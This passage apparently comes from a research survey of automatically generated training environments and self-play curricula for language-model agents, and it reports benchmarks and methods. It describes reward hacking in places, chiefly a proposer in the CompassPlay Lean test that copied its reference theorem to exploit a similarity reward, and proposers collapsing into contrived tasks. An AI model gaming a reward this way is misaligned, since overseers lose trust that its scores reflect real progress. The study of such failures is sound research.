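1. **Scenario.** GPT-5 expands the 100 names into descriptions of 1,000 websites and apps. Filters keep those whose users create and change records, such as shops, and remove news sites and near duplicates.
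2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten specific requests for each scenario. All of them assume that the user has already logged in.
3. **Database.** It designs the tables that the ten tasks require and fills them with sample records. An average environment has about 18 tables and 129 records.
4. **Tools.** It writes a program of about 2,000 lines that gives the agent some 35 tools for reading and changing the database. The agent has no other way to act.
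5. **Checking code.** For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. If the task were to cancel an order, the code might check that this order's status had changed and that no other order's had.

The system runs the database and tool code as GPT-5 writes it and sends any error message back to the model for correction, up to five times. More than 85% of this code ran on the first attempt. Model fees came to about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly six cents per task.

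The grade depends on both the checking code and GPT-5, which acts as a judge and reads the code's findings along with the record of the attempt. Wang and colleagues added the judge because generated software sometimes fails in ways the checking code wasn't written to handle. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and a failure 0, whether the agent or the environment caused it. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the combined grade scored 65.9 on a test of function calling, compared with 60.0 when trained with the code alone and 55.5 with the judge alone.

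### Results on outside benchmarks

To save computing time, Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of the environments. Each training step ran 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, with each of the 1,024 attempts in its own copy of the software. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks not used in training. In the "GPT-5 as simulator" column, GPT-5 made up the software's replies for the same tasks and tools. EnvScaler is another group's set of 191 generated environments.

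| Benchmark | Untrained | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (function calling) | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

Models with 4 and 14 billion parameters also improved on all three benchmarks. At every size, training in working software gave better results than training with GPT-5 as the simulator. Training on ten environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse, while training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further.

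Most of the improvement in function calling came on short tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on tasks needing the fewest tool calls but only one point on tasks needing the most. Some of the gain on short tasks may reflect better formatting, since training penalised badly formatted calls. On τ²-bench, the gain shrank less with task length, from nine points to between four and five.

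The gains depended on the training method as well as on good environments. Agents often see only the latest part of a long interaction, so Wang and colleagues trained their models on similarly shortened histories. When they trained and tested the 4-billion-parameter model with full histories instead, its scores on all three benchmarks were within half a point of the untrained model's.

### Writing the task first or the solution first

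Agent World Model writes the tasks and then builds software to fit them, so a task may have no solution. Between 24% and 28% of the tasks, depending on the model, went unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but some were probably broken. When they had two other models review 100 of the environments, GPT-5.1 judged that faults blocked 14% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the figure at 11.5%.

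*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the solution. Given written descriptions of a set of tools, a model designs a database and writes the tools' code. It then links pairs of tools where one's output could serve as the other's input. Random walks along these links produce sequences of tool calls, which the model merges. It also adds reasoning steps, such as totalling the prices that an earlier call returned.

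The model then writes a request that this sequence would fulfil. The system runs the sequence and saves the final state of the database as the answer key. An attempt scores 1 if it leaves the database in the same state, by any route, and 0 otherwise. The saved state is reachable because running the sequence produced it, but the request might still leave out something the agent needs to know. The model therefore compares the first and last states of the database and revises the request.

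Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using ten environments and 1,078 tasks, first on examples of correct attempts and then by reinforcement learning. Its scores on τ²-bench rose from 59 to 75 in retail, from 58 to 62 for airlines and from 26 to 76 in telecoms.

Another model played the customer in both training and testing, and its mistakes could make a task impossible even if all the simulation's code worked. Cai and colleagues used a judging model to find attempts that failed for this reason and excluded them from training. Without this step, rewards began to fall late in the run. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer in the telecoms test, the same agent's score rose from 76 to 90.

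At Amazon, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, begin with a fuller plan, which they call a blueprint. It sets out the information needed for a solution, what the environment must contain and how to check the result. In their main example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific vendors are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out what this means:

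- It must find the 96 relevant deliveries in a log of 800 and calculate that 78 of them, or 81.25%, arrived on time.
- It must find the required rate, 90%, in a separate table of policies, and conclude that the vendors are falling short.
- It must avoid several planted distractions. One policy gives a threshold of 85% for a different measure, eight deliveries belong to vendors who have moved to another region, and the log shows only 50 rows at a time.

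The system computes the correct answer by running the planned solution on the finished database, rather than using a figure the model wrote earlier. People can adjust the difficulty by changing how vague the request is, how many distractions there are and how much reasoning the task needs.

Noronha and colleagues compared tasks from two settings of AutoGym with tasks from Agent World Model and human experts, using the same seven tools. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted every task eight times. A task counted as hard if its average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8.

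| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The comparison shows that people can control the difficulty of generated tasks. It doesn't show that writing the solution first makes this possible, because AutoGym also added vague wording and distractions, and no version changed only the order of work. The lower settings may be more useful for training a model like Opus, since they produce over three times as many tasks of medium difficulty.

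Broken tasks can also make a set look harder than it is. Before repairs, 57% of the 350 candidates at the higher settings were hard for Opus. After the system repaired or discarded faulty tasks in three rounds, 39% of the remaining 280 were hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 110, largely because faults had made many of them appear hard.

### What a price of eight cents leaves out

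*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates environments for assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a user's email, files and online services. A person describes the kind of task wanted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the request, the sample data and the scoring rules. Generating 1,040 environments cost $80 in model fees, or about eight cents each. Li and colleagues built the set as a benchmark, but they propose using the same method to generate training tasks.

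ClawEnvKit reports that its environments match or exceed human-made ones in coherence and clarity, and cost 13,800 times less. But a coherent, clearly worded request can still be impossible to carry out. ClawEnvKit checks the format by rule and confirms that the task covers everything in the original description. To check that a task is solvable, it uses a single model call to look for contradictions, such as a request to fetch tomorrow's emails. A broken sequence of steps would be much harder to find this way.

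The $80 price also covers only model fees, so it excludes the work that went into the existing benchmark behind these environments. People wrote that benchmark's tasks, and the environments use simulated services based on its services.

Even if half of the environments were broken, the working ones would cost only about 15 cents each in fees. Finding out which ones work may cost more. AutoGym's fees were $2 to $4 per task, and for the productivity tasks in the table, people also inspected every task the system kept.

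### Websites that look right but do not work

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated environments fail. They had a language model generate 500 websites for uses such as shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be carried out, and the average site had 12.4 defects.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The site looked plausible, but it had four faults:

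- The link to the shopping cart led nowhere.
- The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another.
- The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart.
- The grader waited for the order's status to become "placed", but no button on the site could make that change.

No agent could have earned the reward for completing this task. Under GRPO, a task that the agent always fails only wastes computing time. If the system also rewards partial progress, such a task can do more harm, because it may teach the agent to repeat steps that never lead to completion.

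Zhang and colleagues' system repaired the sites before training. Simple programs checked for missing pages and invalid data, while four model-based reviewers examined structure, content, consistency and whether each task could be completed. The system then ranked the defects by severity and by how many other problems depended on them. It repaired only the affected parts, checked them again and repeated the process until it found a working sequence of actions for each task.

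Three rounds raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 90.7%, and the full process, which took an average of 18 minutes per site, raised it to 94.8%. Fixed rules alone reached 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 reviewer reached 70.4%, which suggests that one model call is a weak test of whether a task is possible.

The repair system could have learned to satisfy its own checker without making the tasks work, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the results independently. A separately written search program found that 92.9% of a sample of tasks were feasible, and the researchers could complete 91.7% of the tasks they tried by hand.

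They then trained an agent on the raw and repaired sites. The agent was a small network that chooses which page element to click or fill in, not a language model. The table shows its success rate on three outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Raw sites | Repaired sites, reward for completion | Repaired sites, reward for progress too |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
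| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

Both the repairs and the progress rewards seem to have helped, although the first step on WebArena is within the margin of error. A language model might respond differently, since it starts with much more knowledge of how websites work.

The most common defects weren't the most harmful. When Zhang and colleagues put single defects back into repaired sites, faults in the text often made little difference to training, while a missing submit button or an inaccessible form did much more damage. The number of defects is therefore a poor measure of how useful an environment is. Agent World Model improved its agents even though the two reviewing models found bugs in 74% and 83% of the sampled environments, perhaps because most of those bugs did not stop an agent from completing its task.

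### Explorer-Zero: acting before setting the task

A proposer can also avoid impossible tasks by completing each one before setting it, as Alice did in the early self-play experiments. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models working in existing simulated worlds. The proposer first explores and announces a provisional task. It then carries out the task, marks any subtasks it completes, and writes the final request. The system saves the state of the world after each subtask and at the end.

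The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the request. If it reaches the saved final state, its reward is 1. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached at some point. Subtasks that only look something up don't change the state, so to get credit for one, the solver must make the same query and get the same result.

Partial rewards let the solver learn from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose a task has two subtasks, and three of eight failed attempts complete one of them while the other five complete none. If only completing the whole task were rewarded, every advantage would be zero. With partial rewards, the three better attempts each have an advantage of about 1.29, and the others have about −0.77. In training on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, about 22% of attempts earned no reward by the end, compared with 39% without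 subtasks.

As in R-Zero, the proposer's reward is highest when the rate is one half, but here the rate measures verified success rather than agreement between answers. The proposer also receives small bonuses for marking subtasks and using a variety of actions.

The table compares this form of self-play with reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. The AppWorld results are for a 30-billion-parameter model, and the others are for a 4-billion-parameter one.

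| World | Untrained | Explorer-Zero | Human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld (apps) | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-written tasks, and using both gave the best result. However, the combined run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks, so some of its advantage may come from training for longer.

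When the proposer wrote tasks from a description of AppWorld without exploring it, and the solver's most common final state served as the answer, the success rate was 29.5%. Having the proposer explore and complete the task first raised the rate to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Subtasks helped most on the most complex test tasks.

Explorer-Zero starts with simulated software that people built and tested. According to Liu and colleagues, AppWorld's developers reported spending five months of human effort on generating its data. The proposer writes the tasks and answer keys, but people still have to do the harder job of building reliable software.

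### Faults, realism and unclear goals

Hidden faults are the easiest of the method's limits to manage, because running the software can reveal many of them. Completing a task once, which can be done without human help, proves that the task is possible, but it doesn't prove that the request is clear or that the grader accepts every valid solution. In Explorer-Zero, for example, an agent might satisfy the wording of a request and still leave the world in a different state from the saved one.

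Realism is harder to measure. A judging model gave AutoGym's productivity tasks 78 out of 100 for how closely their tools resembled real ones, the tasks' lowest score on any measure. Agent World Model leaves out logins and situations where the agent should refuse to act. After training, its 8-billion-parameter model scored about six points lower on a test of avoiding inappropriate tool calls, possibly because the reward always encouraged using tools. The best model trained in these environments completed only 12% of the tasks involving real online services.

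Simulated software is limited most by the need for a result that can be checked. A database can show whether an agent issued a refund, but not whether it handled a complaint tactfully or gave sound advice in a long report. For open-ended work, AutoGym relies partly on a judging model, and ClawEnvKit lets such a model determine up to 55% of a score. Better software won't remove this limit, because there is no reliable standard for judging such work.

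## Choosing tasks by how much the learner gains

Most systems described so far reward a proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty. A medium pass rate makes learning possible but doesn't determine what the solver learns.

Suppose a solver passes four of eight attempts at each of two tasks. One task requires discarding false solutions to an equation, and the solver often forgets to check. The other requires multiplying two seven-digit numbers in text, and the solver often makes mistakes. GRPO assigns the same advantages in both cases, and a difficulty reward scores the two tasks equally. But learning to check solutions could help with much of mathematics, while practice at long multiplication may help with little else.

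Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress is an older idea. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) trained a teacher to choose sub-tasks for a student in simulated control problems and rewarded it based on the student's improvement. The main obstacle with language models is the compute required, because measuring progress directly means training a large model on the proposed tasks and then testing it.

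### SOAR: measuring the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) accepted this drawback in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. To help a model with problems on which ordinary reinforcement learning stalls, they collected competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They used half for training and half for testing.

Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a proposer and a solver. Each step works as follows:

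1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten short steps.
3. The system tests the trained copy on 64 of the hard training problems.
4. Every question in the set earns the proposer the same reward, which is the copy's accuracy minus the accuracy of the solver before training. The system averages this over several repeated training runs to reduce noise.

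The solver then returns to its earlier state, unless recent rewards are high enough. In that case, the system keeps the copy trained on the best set, and later rewards measure improvement over that copy. The proposer never receives the hard problems as input and is rewarded only when its questions help the solver with them.

To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained new solvers on the hard problems together with the 128 to 256 questions that had led to these promotions. Solvers trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6% of the test problems from the MATH collection at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of attempts per problem, without new questions, raised it by 2.8. On HARP, a second collection, the questions added 4.2 points. SOAR's questions achieved about three quarters of the gain from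 adding all 6,750 human-written training problems from MATH.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three proposers in the same way but rewarded them for questions of medium difficulty. One of the three collapsed, and its questions gave solvers little or no benefit. The proposers' questions also became repetitive, with an estimated total of about 11 distinct ideas in a set of 128, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for proposers rewarded for measured gains.

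Many of SOAR's helpful questions had wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of the questions well posed but only 33% of the answers fully correct. One question was to find "the value of x" in *f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 1)/(*x* − 1), which has no single answer, but its listed answer was 2. The proposers rewarded for difficulty wrote correct answers 55% of the time, but their questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more for a stuck solver than correct answers.

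The untrained model's questions sometimes helped as much as SOAR's, but less reliably, so training seems mainly to have made the proposer more consistent. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, which was not used in the reward, the trained proposers had little advantage over the untrained one.

### CompassPlay: estimating the gain

SOAR also gives every question in a set the same reward, so a useless question can be rewarded because others in the set are useful. *CompassPlay* avoids this problem and the extra training runs by estimating each task's effect from gradients.

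The estimate starts with reference problems that have known solutions. The model's loss on a solution is low when the model assigns the solution's tokens a high probability. The gradient of this loss has one number for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

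Let θ be the solver's weights, *L* its average loss on the reference solutions, and *g* the gradient of its loss on a checked solution to the proposed task. If the solver takes a small step of size η to learn that solution, the benefit to the reference problems is

*U* = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − η*g*)

Over a short enough step the loss changes almost in a straight line, at a rate given by its own gradient, *g*_ref. This gives

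*U* ≈ η ⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum over all weights of the product of the two gradients' values. Learning the task should make the solver better at the reference problems if the inner product is positive, and worse if it is negative.

The inner product also grows with the size of *g*, so a proposer could raise it by writing tasks with large gradients that point in no better a direction. CompassPlay's reward divides by the length of each gradient, leaving only the cosine of the angle between them:

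reward = ⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩ ÷ (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖)

For a model with only two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and one with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6, even if the solver passes both half the time. The score is the cosine between the two gradients, so a task with gradient (8, 6) also scores 0.8, although its inner product with the reference is ten times as large. In single runs, using the cosine instead of the inner product improved final results by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths.

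The proposer receives this reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so difficulty still matters. The estimate is also indirect, because it describes a small step of learning to imitate a solution, while the solver trains by reinforcement learning.

### What the estimate gained

The first test used Absolute Zero's Python tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 maths problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. CompassPlay averaged 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on maths over the last quarter of training. Training with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward gave scores 1.5 points lower on coding and 2.7 points lower on maths, and the single run that trained only the solver scored 3.4 and 2.3 points lower.

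The coding gain is better supported than the maths gain. With three runs for each reward, the standard deviation between CompassPlay's runs was 0.2 points on coding but 2.9 on maths, which is larger than the maths gain.

A CompassPlay run took 95 GPU hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward, mainly because of the extra gradients. The table compares the two methods after equal amounts of computing. Its last row gives each method's final score, which differs slightly from the averages above.

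| GPU hours used | Coding, difficulty reward | Coding, CompassPlay | Maths, difficulty reward | Maths, CompassPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| 40 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 60 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| 69 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| End of run (71 or 95) | 57.6 | 59.2 | 47.9 | 50.6 |

For most of the run, the extra computing cancelled out the benefit of better tasks. At 69 hours, CompassPlay led by a point or less. Its advantage is clearer at the end, when the model trained with the difficulty reward had stopped improving on maths, but nobody trained that model for 95 hours to see whether it would catch up.

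SOAR did badly in the same comparison. The solver scored lower after training than before it on both coding and maths. Twenty steps took 109 GPU hours because each step needed 16 separate training runs, which is good evidence that SOAR needs a lot of compute. The comparison is weak evidence about how well SOAR works, because it was one run of a reimplementation that departed from the original in five ways, on a model that was not stuck.

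### When the proposer copied its reference

The second test used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The solver tried to prove 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received one theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a related statement for the solver to practice on. This test had no outside set of solutions, so the reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed.

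The proposer could exploit this reward by repeating the seed with the variables renamed. The proof is then nearly the same, so the gradients point in nearly the same direction and the reward is close to its maximum, even though the solver learns almost nothing new. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements were close copies of their seeds. At iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to the seed apart from names and spacing.

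To stop this, *CompassPlay* multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − *J*, where *J* is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both statements divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has *J* = 1 and earns nothing. The share of close copies then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end. But the solver proved fewer theorems when the proposer was rewarded only for differing from the seed than when it was rewarded for difficulty.

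With both factors, the solver proved 2,031 theorems in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU hours. By that stage the solver was finding new proofs slowly, so even a small lead of 21 theorems corresponds to many hours of computing. Each method ran once, and a second run could easily change the size of the saving.

### DiagEvo: keeping a record of mistakes

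Another approach is to find out why the solver fails and write tasks that address the cause. DiagEvo, the system by Wei and colleagues that outscored R-Zero in the earlier comparison, does this with a separate diagnosing model. When the solver gets a question wrong, the diagnosing model compares the failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and finds the first point where their reasoning differs. It then describes the mistake in general terms, without the numbers from that question.

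In one case, the solver was given the equation log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3. Both attempts found two candidate values, but only one attempt checked that *x* was greater than 5, which the logarithms require. The diagnosing model recorded the cause as failing to check which values are allowed. In a later round, the proposer wrote a different sort of question with the same trap, asking for the sum of the solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. The solver had earlier accepted both 3 and −2, but after more practice it rejected −2, which doesn't satisfy the original equation.

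The system records how often each cause of failure recurs, and the proposer targets the frequent ones more often. Once the solver's answers to questions about a cause agree at least 70% of the time on average, the system marks that cause as mastered. As fewer failures remain on record, the proposer more often writes questions freely, which can reveal new weaknesses. A question also qualifies only if its leading answer gets at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second.

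On Qwen3-8B, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five maths tests, 4.5 points more than R-Zero. A version that kept the stricter vote but generated all its questions without targeting recorded mistakes scored 69.5%, so the targeting added 2.8 points. Diagnosis took less than 6% of the training time.

DiagEvo changes the proposer's instructions but keeps R-Zero's reward for split votes. It also judges mastery by whether the solver's answers agree, so it can mark a cause as mastered when the solver has become consistently wrong. The record slowed the decline in label quality. On a shared set of questions from the fifth round, majority votes were right 65% of the time with neither the record nor the stricter vote, 72% with the record alone and 75% with both. DiagEvo still peaked after five rounds and had lost almost a point by the seventh.

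### A model that sets its own training conditions

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model in training diagnose its own weaknesses. Qwen3-4B learned to guide several agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. A human-written program generated the puzzles. After each of three training rounds, the model read a breakdown of its failures by grid size and type, then chose new settings for the generator. For each grid size, it set the share of the 4,000 training puzzles, the density of holes, and how often an agent would have to wait for another to pass.

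All the training puzzles had two agents, while the test puzzles had three, four or five. The table shows the share of test puzzles for which the trained model found valid paths.

| Who chose the settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one random choice, never changed) | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The model before training | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model as it trained | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
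| The model as it trained, also told the details of the training algorithm | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The model got better at choosing its own practice as it learned to solve the puzzles. Before training, it chose only small grids for the first round. The trained version chose grids of every size, but only 5% of the puzzles, and later 3%, used the largest grids, where it was learning little. Extra information about the algorithm made its choices worse than random ones, perhaps by distracting it from the failures.

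A single random setting is an easy baseline to beat, and a person might also have improved on it quickly. Chen and colleagues also chose the best of six versions of the prompt based on scores on the test puzzles, which probably inflates the result. They report that the small model outperformed GPT-5.4 and three other leading models, but their tables compare how well these models solve the puzzles, not how well they design training.

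### SPADE: testing whether a hint helps

SPADE, the system by Liu and colleagues, uses hints as G-Zero does, but it also checks whether they improve the result. One model writes an environment as a program, together with a hint, and then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The program scores every attempt. The difference,

average reward with the hint − average reward without it,

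is a rough measure of what the solver could still learn. If it succeeds either way, it has mastered the task. If it fails either way, the task is too hard or broken. A large difference shows that success is possible and that the solver lacks something the hint supplies. In one environment, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint.

The prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, but a hint can still reveal most of the steps. In another example, the hint supplied nearly the whole sequence of tests the solver needed to run, and the average reward rose from 0 to 1. That difference shows that the task is solvable, but it is little evidence of whether practice would teach the solver to find the sequence.

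The hint determines only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% is a difficulty reward, which is highest when the solver succeeds in 40–60% of its attempts. The proposer also receives passages from a collection of 15,000 documents and examples of earlier environments where hints helped. The table shows the best average score on eight tests for each version of the system, using a 30-billion-parameter model.

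| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full system | 58.3 |
| Reward for tasks with unusually high or low success | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Proposer not trained, no earlier environments | 40.5 |

The full system did 5.3 points better than the fixed set from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which suggests that fitting environments to the learner can matter more than the ability of the model that writes them. But the fixed set was also made without the record of earlier environments, so fitting may not explain the whole difference. Most of the gain came on generated puzzles, where scores rose by an average of 13 points, compared with about 3 on competition maths, science and programming.

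These comparisons don't test the difficulty reward without the hint, but results from the smaller models suggest the hint may add little. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, hints lowered the solver's success for long stretches of training, and the system counts such cases as zero. Both models still improved by more than five points.

*SWE-growth* replaces the hint with a stronger teacher model and selects software tasks that the teacher can solve much more often than the student can. Starting from 101 issues, its student reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the repository tests described at the start. The method estimates the gap between teacher and student from four to eight attempts each, which is noisy enough that one lucky attempt can decide whether a task qualifies. It also excludes any task the teacher can't solve, even if the student could have learned it another way.

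### EnvHarness: changing environments that already work

Tasks aimed at a solver's weakness are useless if they're broken. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project mostly from Google Cloud, reduces the risk of broken tasks by altering existing environments and keeping their human-written graders. A model reviews the solver's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a layer of code around the environment. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the code might hide the mug in a drawer so the solver has to search for it. It might also shorten the description of the room or block an action that the solver relies on too much. The system then runs new attempts and rejects changes that make the task impossible or leave it too easy.

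In most of the experiments, the system turned the solver's attempts into written advice for later prompts and left the solver's weights unchanged. With advice from 300 altered environments, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 54.8% of a set of software tasks. It solved 52.1% with advice from the original environments, 50.4% with advice from newly generated ones and 47.7% with no advice.

The results are more mixed in the one comparison that used reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on household tasks, and altered environments raised its success rate on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On unfamiliar types, it scored 88.8%, slightly below the 89.6% from the original environments. Like DiagEvo, EnvHarness selects tasks without first measuring whether they taught the solver anything.

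### Who chooses the reference problems

To measure a gain, someone has to choose what the solver should get better at. SOAR used a set of competition problems with known answers, and CompassPlay's coding test used 32 maths problems. The proposer wrote roughly 38,000 candidate tasks in each of those runs, so a very small amount of human work influenced a large amount of practice. The maths problems also make the comparison with Absolute Zero slightly uneven, because they guided only CompassPlay's proposer, and its gain looked largest in maths.

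The systems that diagnose weaknesses depend on similar but less obvious choices. DiagEvo's reward uses no reference problems, but Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to tune the system and decide which version of the solver to keep. Chen and colleagues chose both the few settings the model could change and the validation puzzles it used to learn about its failures. In SPADE, people named six skills for the proposer to cover, such as spatial reasoning and optimization. When Liu and colleagues reduced the list to two, the best average score fell from 58.3 to 53.7.

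If a model also wrote the reference problems, a rising score would show only that the solver had improved at whatever the model chose, and the score would be easier to exploit. SOAR and the coding version of CompassPlay hide their reference problems from the proposer so it can't copy them. In the Lean test, the proposer could see the theorem its reward was based on, and copying became its main strategy within 75 iterations.

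## Why long self-play runs stop improving

Most of the experiments described so far were short. R-Zero's published gains come from three rounds of training, and few of the other systems ran for more than ten. To keep improving on its own tasks, a model needs a loop that works for much longer.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows accuracy on held-out maths problems for five of them. Two older methods, STaR and SPIN, train a model on its own answers to existing questions, so they have no proposer.

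| Method | Best accuracy | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified loop | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% | 9 | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% | 7 | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |

Every method improved, levelled off and then got worse. The simplified loop declined the most. Wang and colleagues first call that run R-Zero, but they explain in their appendix that it is a basic version that lacks R-Zero's question filter and difficulty reward and uses known correct answers instead of votes. R-Zero itself took longer to decline and lost only about four points. In its developers' own tests, it had peaked after three rounds, so the timing of the peak depends heavily on how much training each round contains.

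A long run can fail in at least four ways:

- **Proposer collapse:** the proposer drifts towards repetitive or contrived tasks that still earn it reward.
- **Loss of variety in the solver:** the solver settles on a few ways of answering and stops finding new solutions.
- **Wrong labels:** votes or self-written answers reward mistakes, as happened increasingly often in R-Zero.
- **Exhausted material:** the tasks are sound and the grades correct, but the solver has already learned what the tasks can teach.

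These problems often occur together, and one can lead to another, so the most useful experiments remove one possible cause and check whether the decline still happens.

### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning that a loop was running out of material. After each round, they fit a small language model, Pythia-160M, to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how poorly it predicts the next round's text:

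information gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the previous round

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the small model assigns to it, so surprising text has a high loss. If the average loss is 1.0 for the round the model was fitted to and 1.3 for the next, the gain is 0.3. If the two rounds contain the same kind of text, the gain is zero. With a perfect fit, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of text is from the old one, plus the change in entropy, which measures how much more varied the text has become.

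The runs went through three phases. At first the gain was positive and accuracy rose. The gain then approached zero and accuracy levelled off. In the last phase the gain stayed near zero and accuracy fell. In the simplified loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9, though accuracy had already dropped from 43.0% to 38.3% by round 8.

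The proposed stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds. In the six runs, it would have kept versions of the model that averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after round 15. The best version from each run averaged 47.2%. Checking accuracy on held-out problems worked slightly better than the rule, averaging 47.0%, but requires problems with known answers.

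The measure doesn't show whether new text is useful, because the small model would also predict nonsense poorly. It also compares each round only with the one before, so a proposer that returned to questions from several rounds earlier could appear to be producing new material.

### When the solver loses variety

To see what the solver had lost, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in the simplified loop. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75% to 56%. The average number of different correct methods per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

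The solver's accuracy on a single attempt fell too, which merely settling on its best method for each problem should not have caused. The solver must also have settled on wrong answers to problems it could once solve.

A solver can decline like this without any proposer. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. In a single long run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The tasks did not change and the grader ran the code, so neither a bad proposer nor wrong labels can explain the fall.

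Lin attributes the collapse to excessive optimization, which narrows the model's behaviour around patterns that once earned reward. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO, and unstable updates may have made the collapse more severe. But when Lin trained models in ten consecutive runs of 20 steps, accuracy fell by an average of about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run, with GRPO as well as REINFORCE. GRPO mainly helped the model carry more of its progress into the next run.

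### Self-Guided Self-Play

In the fullest study of long runs with a proposer, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play levels off because the proposer learns to exploit a reward based only on difficulty. To test this, they measured how many problems from a fixed, hard set a model could eventually solve.

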